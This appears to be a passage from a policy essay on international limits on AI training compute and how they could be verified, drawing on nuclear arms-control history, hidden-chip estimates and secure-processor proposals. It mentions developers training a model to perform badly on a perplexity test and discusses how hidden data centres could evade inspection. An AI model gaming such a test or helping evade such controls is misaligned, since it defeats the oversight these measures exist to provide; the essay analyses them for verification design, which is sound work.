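MIRI would prefer to limit capability directly, but argues that developers can measure a model's abilities only after training it, which may be too late. Inspectors could partly solve this by testing the model at intervals during training, and the draft treaty would let them ask for copies and order a pause. But a dangerous ability might appear between two tests, as the earlier example of a 30-step attack suggests, so the limit would have to be well below the level that worries people.

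Al Ramiah and colleagues would keep the compute limit and use tests to update it. When a model reaches a given score with less compute than any earlier model needed, officials would lower the limit. Kimi K2 Thinking outscored GPT-4 with a fifth of the compute, so this rule would have cut a limit based on GPT-4 to a fifth or less. Tests of general ability are easier to design than tests for every possible danger, but the method works only if general ability and danger rise together.

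In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed a limit based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's uncertainty about the next token is, on average, the same as in a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a rule would set a minimum and require training to stop when a model reached it. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss in the scaling laws. A model with a loss of 2.0 has a perplexity of 7.4. Under the 2020 scaling law, doubling the compute would cut the loss to 1.93 and the perplexity to 6.9.

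A limit on how low a model's perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts text) may go wouldn't go out of date when algorithms improved, because a more efficient model would still reach the limit, only with less compute. Developers can also measure perplexity throughout a training run and see when they are nearing the limit, which is hard to do with an ability that appears late. But reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily, can make a model much better at solving problems without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity also depends on the test text and on how the model divides words into tokens, so a rule would need a standard test on private text. Even then, a developer could train a model to predict badly during the test.

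Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, would limit speed instead. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for legislation that includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, alongside risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside companies, and a general pacing of development. A speed limit could be a waiting period before a model built largely by AI systems can help build the next one.

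Suppose that each new model has four times the effective compute of the last. If developers had to wait six months between models, effective compute could grow at most 16-fold a year. With no limits, if AI systems could finish a new model every month, it would grow about 17-million-fold a year. A waiting period would also stay relevant as algorithms improved. But a developer could save up its improvements and make each step larger. If it took a 16-fold step every six months, effective compute would grow 256-fold a year.

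Officials would also have to decide when AI had "largely built" a model, and a company could keep enough people involved to stay outside the definition. If rivals didn't also wait, a six-month delay would use up most of the seven-month American lead that Epoch measured.

Halting production of chips that can train large models would restrict every use of computing power, including running more copies of a model. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible because TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a milder version, production quotas like those the United States sets for controlled drugs.

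Halting chip production would stop the stock from growing, but the existing chips could still complete a run at the highest proposed ceiling. Koopmanschap and Barten put the stock at 20.2 million chips. If each matched an H100 running at half its rated speed, 1 percent of them could complete 10^27 FLOP in under four months. If existing chips were removed too, Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others time to respond. Scher's group decided against removal because people could no longer use the AI systems that the group considers safe.

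### The case against counting and capping

Opponents object that arms control is the wrong model for a general-purpose technology. A warhead has one use, but a single AI model can help a chemist find a drug and help a criminal break into a bank. The harm depends on who uses the model and what protections are in place, and a ceiling addresses neither. A kilogram of uranium-235 is the same in every country and every year, whereas the capability gained from a FLOP rises each year and varies between laboratories. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the relation between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for compute thresholds to work well as policy.

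Amodei opposes a pause on other grounds. He considers it infeasible, fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and thinks that careful developers can make the technology safe while delivering large benefits in medicine and science. His company would lose a great deal under a low ceiling, but Scher and colleagues accept several of the same drawbacks. Their treaty would give up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, hurt investors, risk exposing secrets to inspectors, and give governments surveillance powers they could abuse.

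Supporters of a ceiling reply that a limit can be useful without measuring danger exactly, and that governments can revise it as they learn more. The draft treaty allows exceptions for safe uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, even above 10^24 FLOP. The European Commission can already change its trigger without sending the whole law back through parliament. Revising the limit is a good answer to the complaint that the first number will be wrong, but it is less convincing if no number would stay meaningful for long, because officials would then have to keep revising the limit with little to guide them.

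The limit on computer exports kept rising as ordinary machines improved and manufacturers asked for relief. A trigger meant to pick out only the leading models also has to rise as developers use more compute. But a ceiling meant to keep capability from rising has to fall, and each cut would outlaw work that had been legal the day before, so the companies affected would have strong reasons to resist.

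Under the draft treaty, the head of its technical body could lower the ceiling immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. A treaty could instead lower the ceiling to a third of its previous level every year unless both governments agreed to stop. Delay would then lead to a stricter ceiling, although the ceiling might keep falling after research had slowed.

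Governments can't keep lowering a ceiling forever, because eventually too many people will own enough hardware to exceed it. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden computers to fail before the other parts of enforcement do. One reader raised an extreme case with MIRI, in which superintelligence needs only 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in about 27 hours. The reader argued that a ban would then be so impractical to enforce that governments should plan on not having to enforce one.

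## How large a hidden violation must be before it matters

No government can expect inspectors to find every breach of a limit, so it has to decide how large a breach they must be able to find. Paul Nitze gave the standard American answer in 1988, when the Senate was considering the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished a class of American and Soviet ground-launched missiles. *Senate Executive Report 111-6* quotes his definition, under which verification is effective if the United States would notice any "militarily significant" move beyond the limits early enough to respond and deny the other side the benefit.

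A militarily significant violation is a breach large enough to change the military outcome before the other side can respond, so the threshold depends partly on how quickly that side can act. Fifty hidden missiles might be significant to a country that needs two years to answer them but trivial to one that can load spare warheads within weeks.

How much a hidden violation matters also depends on the violator's existing forces. In *FMCT Verification* (2009), Ford, a former American arms control official, applied Nitze's standard to a proposed ban on producing material for nuclear weapons. China then had perhaps 200 to 300 warheads, and Ford thought that material for another 30 wouldn't entirely upset the balance. For a country with no nuclear weapons, material for even one or two would be significant. He concluded that inspectors might be able to verify a ban that covered only the nuclear-armed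 states, but probably not one that covered every country.

### Breaches without military effect

American officials in the 1970s called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they were confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time. The Reagan administration wanted a stricter standard, which it called "effective verification", because it expected the Soviet Union to commit small violations as well and believed that ignoring them would hurt the United States politically. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the two standards looked much alike by the time officials defended treaties before the Senate.

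Secretary of State James Baker later added that inspectors should also be able to detect patterns of marginal violations that pose no immediate risk. This is a sensible answer to the problem of gradual steps, but it still requires much less than finding every breach.

In *Presidential Report to the Congress*, the physicist Hafemeister reviewed six Soviet violations of the INF Treaty that the American government had listed. Soviet crews had moved missiles on their launchers when they should have separated them, left two missiles at a base, and parked others just outside the sites where they were to be destroyed. For ten days the Soviets also refused to let Americans x-ray missiles leaving a factory. Hafemeister judged none of these violations militarily significant and attributed most of them to sloppiness. In the same period the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles.

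A probable seventh violation was more serious. In early 1990 the United States learned that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had 72 Soviet-made SS-23 missiles, a type the Soviet Union was supposed to have eliminated by the previous November. The Soviet government said it had transferred them before the treaty took effect. The 72 missiles equaled about 4 percent of the number the Soviet Union destroyed under the treaty. A government that treated any breach as the end of the treaty would have risked losing the whole reduction because of these missiles.

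People can also agree that a breach occurred but disagree about its significance. The Soviet Union built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that clearly violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Hafemeister thought it would have been militarily insignificant for shooting down American missiles. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* put missile-tracking radars among the most serious Soviet violations. Part of this disagreement is about timing, because one radar was little use as a defence by itself but could have been the slow first step towards a nationwide defence.

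The stricter standard also produces more false accusations, because a small apparent breach may be a measurement error. In 1987 six American agencies split evenly over whether the Soviet Union had probably tested weapons above the 150-kiloton limit. The answer depended on a correction for the different rock under the American and Soviet test sites. President Reagan broke the tie by alleging a "likely" violation. Measurements at the Soviet site in 1988 undermined the charge, and President George H. W. Bush withdrew it in 1990. Hafemeister, who had been the State Department's technical lead on the question, thought politics had influenced the original finding.

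### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the Americans asked for seven. An article on AI verification in War on the Rocks argues that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, and that neither came from a technical expert.

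The changes in each side's offers support this. According to Time, the United States suggested 20 inspections in 1960, while the Soviet Union offered three. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer in 1961, saying that the West wanted to send spies, and Khrushchev again offered two or three in a December 1962 letter, according to the Arms Control Association. The Americans came down to 10 and then to seven. In April 1963 the American and British ambassadors reportedly proposed 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year, according to Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*. Better seismology explains part of the American retreat, but not why seven was the minimum while officials were privately considering five or six.

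A rough calculation shows what was at stake. Suppose that 70 tremors a year look suspicious, that five of them are secret tests, and that inspectors choose which ones to visit at random. If a test that escapes notice is worth G to the cheater in total and getting caught costs C, a chance p of getting caught deters cheating when

p × C > (1 − p) × G.

| Inspections a year | Chance of catching at least one of five tests | How many times the gain the penalty must be |
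|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 4.0 |
| 5 | 32% | 2.1 |
| 7 | 42% | 1.4 |
| 20 | 82% | 0.2 |

The chance of catching a cheat rises smoothly with the number of inspections, so there is no threshold between three and seven at which inspections become sufficient. Three are enough if Soviet leaders think the harm from exposure would be more than four times what they could gain from five tests. Whether they think so depends on Soviet politics and the value of small weapons, and seismologists have no special knowledge of either. The Harvard Crimson reported the American view that the Soviet Union could conceal underground tests below five kilotons, so part of the dispute was about whether tests that small mattered.

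In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)*, Kennedy's science adviser proposed a way around the deadlock. About three-quarters of Soviet earthquakes occurred in the Kurile Islands and Kamchatka, remote areas where the Soviet Union had few military secrets. The United States could accept three inspections a year anywhere in the Soviet Union and ask for two or three more limited to these areas. Wiesner thought this would deter secret tests about as well as a general quota of five or six.

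His plan might have met both governments' concerns, but the negotiations ended without it. On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections altogether, according to a telegram published by the Office of the Historian. The treaty signed that summer banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each country could monitor from outside the other's territory, and left underground tests legal. The two governments couldn't agree on how much uncertainty to accept in a larger ban, so they chose a smaller one.

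### A margin for cheating

The same reasoning gives a condition for any numerical limit. Let L be the legal limit, D the largest excess likely to go unnoticed before others can respond, and T the level at which danger begins. The limit is safe if

L + D < T.

In Schelling's missile example, L was 400 and T was 800, so D had to stay below 400. For AI, D can be worked out from the number of hidden chips. Suppose a country hides 10,000 H100s and runs them for six months at 40 percent utilisation, meaning that they average 40 percent of their rated speed. Each chip is rated at about 10^15 FLOP/s and six months is about 1.6 × 10^7 seconds, so

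D = 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 1.6 × 10^7 ≈ 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is about 60 times the lowest proposed ceiling, 10^24 FLOP, but only 6 percent of the highest, 10^27. A country could train a model legally up to the ceiling and then continue training it in secret, so the hidden work can add to the legal limit.

When D is much larger than L, lowering the ceiling adds little safety by itself. With 10,000 hidden chips, cutting the ceiling from 10^25 to 10^24 reduces L + D only from 7 × 10^25 to 6.1 × 10^25. A low ceiling can still help if it comes with rules that make hidden chips easier to recognise as illegal. Under MIRI's 16-chip limit, for example, inspectors who find a larger cluster outside a monitored building don't have to prove what it was computing.

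The danger level also falls as algorithms improve. The next table shows how long T would take to fall from an assumed 10^27 to below what the hidden chips could do in six months.

| Hidden H100s | FLOP in six months | Compared with a 10^24 ceiling | Compared with a 10^27 ceiling | Years until T falls below D (threefold a year) | Years until T falls below D (sixfold a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
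| 1,000 | 6 × 10^24 | 6 times | 0.6% | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| 10,000 | 6 × 10^25 | 60 times | 6% | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 100,000 | 6 × 10^26 | 600 times | 60% | 0.4 | 0.3 |

If T falls threefold a year, 10,000 hidden chips will be enough to cross it after about two and a half years. From then on, even a ceiling of zero will be unsafe unless inspectors get better at finding chips or governments respond faster. A ceiling of 10^27 would fail the test on the first day, because L would already equal T.

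Nobody knows T, so a government may prefer to think in probabilities. Suppose, as before, that someone thinks the danger level lies between 10^25 and 10^31 FLOP, with each tenfold step equally likely. A ceiling of 10^24 then carries no risk if everyone obeys it, but a 13 percent risk if someone hides 10,000 chips. After two years of threefold annual progress, that risk rises to 29 percent. With a ceiling of 10^27, the same hidden chips raise the initial risk only from 33 to 34 percent. The main risk therefore comes from cheating when the ceiling is low, and from the legal limit itself when it is high.

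### Finding hidden data centres

The 10,000-chip figure is based on the size of data centre that satellites can reliably detect. Koopmanschap and Barten report that they reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 H100s need. Sites of that size have large cooling equipment that looks out of place on an ordinary building. Below that size, the smaller a site is, the more it looks like other commercial property.

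Joshua Clymer tested software that classifies satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four smaller ones. A method that finds half of such small sites would still miss four in a row about 6 percent of the time, so the test shows that detection gets worse below 10 megawatts but not how much worse. Intelligence agencies may also have methods that don't appear in open research.

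Searching for smaller sites also means checking many more buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, enough to power about 100 H100s. If a search wrongly flagged 1 percent of the sites above 0.1 megawatts, inspectors would have 100 to 300 innocent sites to visit, far more than the seven inspections the Americans and Soviets couldn't agree on.

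Investigators can use sales and company records to trace chips that satellites can't see. Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributes 1.1 million to China as a whole and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these 4.5 million chips too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. If each matched an H100 and one government controlled them all, they could perform 6 × 10^27 FLOP in six months, above every proposed ceiling. This upper bound is unlikely to be reached, because missing records are much more common than secret national stockpiles.

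A government that deliberately hid a site would be harder to catch. Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think the largest would be difficult to hide. They call this part of their estimate very uncertain.

They expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of enforcement to fail as limits are lowered, because the other parts deal with chips that officials already know about. Inspectors can cut the power to a monitored building whether the limit is 10^27 or 10^22, and they can track new chips from the few factories that make them. If inspectors track every new chip, the hidden stock can't grow after the agreement begins, so the search for secret sites matters mainly at the start.

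Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also recommend tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret data centres, partly because distributed training may let ten sites with 1,000 chips each do the work of one with 10,000. But using more sites also gives inspectors more chances to find one. If they have a 10 percent chance of finding each small site, independently of the others, they have a 65 percent chance of finding at least one of the ten. Each extra site also needs staff, any of whom could talk to a foreign government.

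Declared data centres can also contribute to D. Suppose a monitored site has 100,000 H100s and its owner can account for 99 percent of their working time over six months. The remaining 1 percent equals the working time of 1,000 chips over the same period, which could perform 6 × 10^24 FLOP. That hardly matters under a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP but is six times a ceiling of 10^24. To get the unexplained work below the lower ceiling, the owner would have to account for more than 99.8 percent of the chips' working time.

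### What inspectors would learn

More inspection would reduce D, but governments have reasons to refuse it even when they intend to comply. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this problem to explain why arms control is rare. A state needs enough access to judge whether its rival is complying, but that access can also reveal weaknesses in the rival that the state could exploit in a later crisis or war. An agreement is possible only if some amount of inspection can catch serious cheating without exposing anything vital, and for some weapons no such amount exists.

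The trade-off is mildest when outsiders can recognise a weapon from a distance. Satellites can count missile silos without seeing inside them. The trade-off is most severe for biological weapons, because the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological agent, and an inspector who checks it may also learn a company's commercial secrets. Partly for this reason, the Biological Weapons Convention still has no permanent inspection system.

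War on the Rocks places AI data centres between these cases. They are large, use a lot of electricity and depend on a few suppliers, which makes them fairly easy to monitor. But the same chips may run commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. To check that a training run stayed below a limit, an inspector might ask how many chips the owner has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers could also reveal how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

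Better analysis makes it harder to balance detecting violations against protecting secrets. An AI system that can detect a forbidden training run in power and network records might also be able to infer a laboratory's research schedule from them. The inspected government must also consider what a rival could learn from the same records in ten years, with better tools, so it might reject an inspection that would be harmless today.

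Wiesner's proposal for the Kuriles suggests asking for more access where there are fewer secrets. Another response is to collect only what the limit requires. During the preparations for New START, the Arms Control Association (2010) argued that gathering extra intelligence was not a legitimate reason for a verification rule, even though good rules often produce some. War on the Rocks argues that AI agreements should go further and let the inspected side confirm what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, but considers this unproven against a capable state.

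### Checking chips without reading the work

Engineers have proposed several ways to confirm compliance without revealing secrets. One is to repeat a random part of a company's declared computing in a data centre that both governments trust, and check that the results match. Another is to limit the connections between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast internal links but an outside link that is only fast enough to send answers to users, and too slow for large training runs across many groups. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could enforce this limit with physical access to the chips, without seeing any of the owner's software.

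A more ambitious proposal is to put a secure processor next to each AI chip, inside a case that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor would check that the chip was doing its declared work and report only whether the chip had complied. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses how rivals could trust such a device. Each side could supply its own processor, and the chip would lock itself if their outputs differed, so neither side could cheat just by exploiting a hidden flaw in one processor.

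Factories could also make a batch of defective processors, by accident or on purpose. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart one device in a thousand to look for changes. That would catch a batch of 1,000 compromised devices 63 percent of the time. By the same formula, it would catch a batch of 100 only about 10 percent of the time and one of 10,000 almost always. This fits Nitze's standard well, because the batches it would probably miss are small. Aarne and Petrie accept that some people would still get small amounts of unregistered computing power, but expect the most powerful models to remain under control.

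But a small violation can still do harm. Aarne and Petrie note that someone might need to compromise only one device to copy a powerful model out of a secure system. One bad chip may therefore be enough to defeat a rule meant to keep a finished model from spreading, even though a limit on training can still work with a hundred of them.

Scher and Thiergart say that the great majority of these methods need years of research, although they think engineers could design and test one version of the secure processor in under two years and fit it to existing chips. They suggest that governments can often use physical inspection instead until the methods are ready. Inspection would bring back much of the secrecy problem that the technology was meant to solve. Secure processors also do nothing about older chips that a government has kept out of the system.

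### Time to respond

The size of D depends on how long a violation lasts. Ten thousand H100s at 40 percent utilisation perform about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP a day, so they would pass a ceiling of 10^24 in three days but take about eight years to reach 10^27. Under the lower ceiling, inspectors have to find illegal chips before anyone uses them, because a forbidden run could finish before they could arrange a visit.

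Detecting a violation doesn't end it. In a 2010 Carnegie Endowment collection on nuclear abolition, George Perkovich and James Acton argued that enforcement was harder than verification, since even perfect verification wouldn't settle how to defeat a state that chose to break the rules. In the 1970s and 1980s, many American analysts expected their government to detect Soviet cheating and do nothing, because it would lack either the weapons or the political will to respond. When the Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention, the United States could do little except publicise the evidence and prepare for possible attacks.

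Under New START the United States could respond to cheating much more effectively, by putting its submarines and bombers on higher alert and loading them with extra warheads. Defence secretary Robert Gates wrote that Russia could not achieve "militarily significant cheating", according to Fox News (2015). Russia could have hidden quite a lot of warheads before gaining anything from them, because the United States could match the increase.

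Critics warn that if a large reserve makes almost any violation insignificant, officials may never find one worth acting on. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) complained that Russia had broken several of New START's provisions for years, and asked what it would have to do before the State Department declared a significant violation. A government can reasonably tolerate a breach because it has no military effect, but if it never responds, its rival learns that it can cheat without penalty. Baker's concern with patterns of small violations gives officials a reason to object before the balance has changed.

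Spare computing power could serve the same purpose in an AI agreement as spare warheads. Suppose a country discovers that its rival has secretly performed 6 × 10^25 FLOP on 10,000 H100s over six months. If the country has 100,000 H100s in monitored buildings and can lawfully use them once the rival has cheated, it can match that computation in about 18 days. The violation might then matter little, provided the country has equally good algorithms and data. If the country has only 10,000 H100s, it needs another six months, and the violation could be serious. If AI were already improving itself rapidly, even 18 days might be too long.

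A reserve of chips can also frighten the other side. During the New START negotiations, Russian commentators worried about how quickly the United States could add warheads, and the U.S. Senate committee that reviewed the treaty thought Russia might build up its own reserves in response. The problem would be worse with computing power, because 100,000 H100s could pass a ceiling of 10^24 operations in about seven hours. Each government would rely on the other's inspectors, locks and good faith to keep the other's reserve from being used to break the limit.

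Being able to catch up also helps only if the danger is a rival getting ahead. If superintelligence would kill everyone regardless of who built it, as MIRI's researchers fear, a second country gains nothing by building one 18 days later. To prevent that, governments would have to find the hidden chips and switch them off before the training run reached the danger level.
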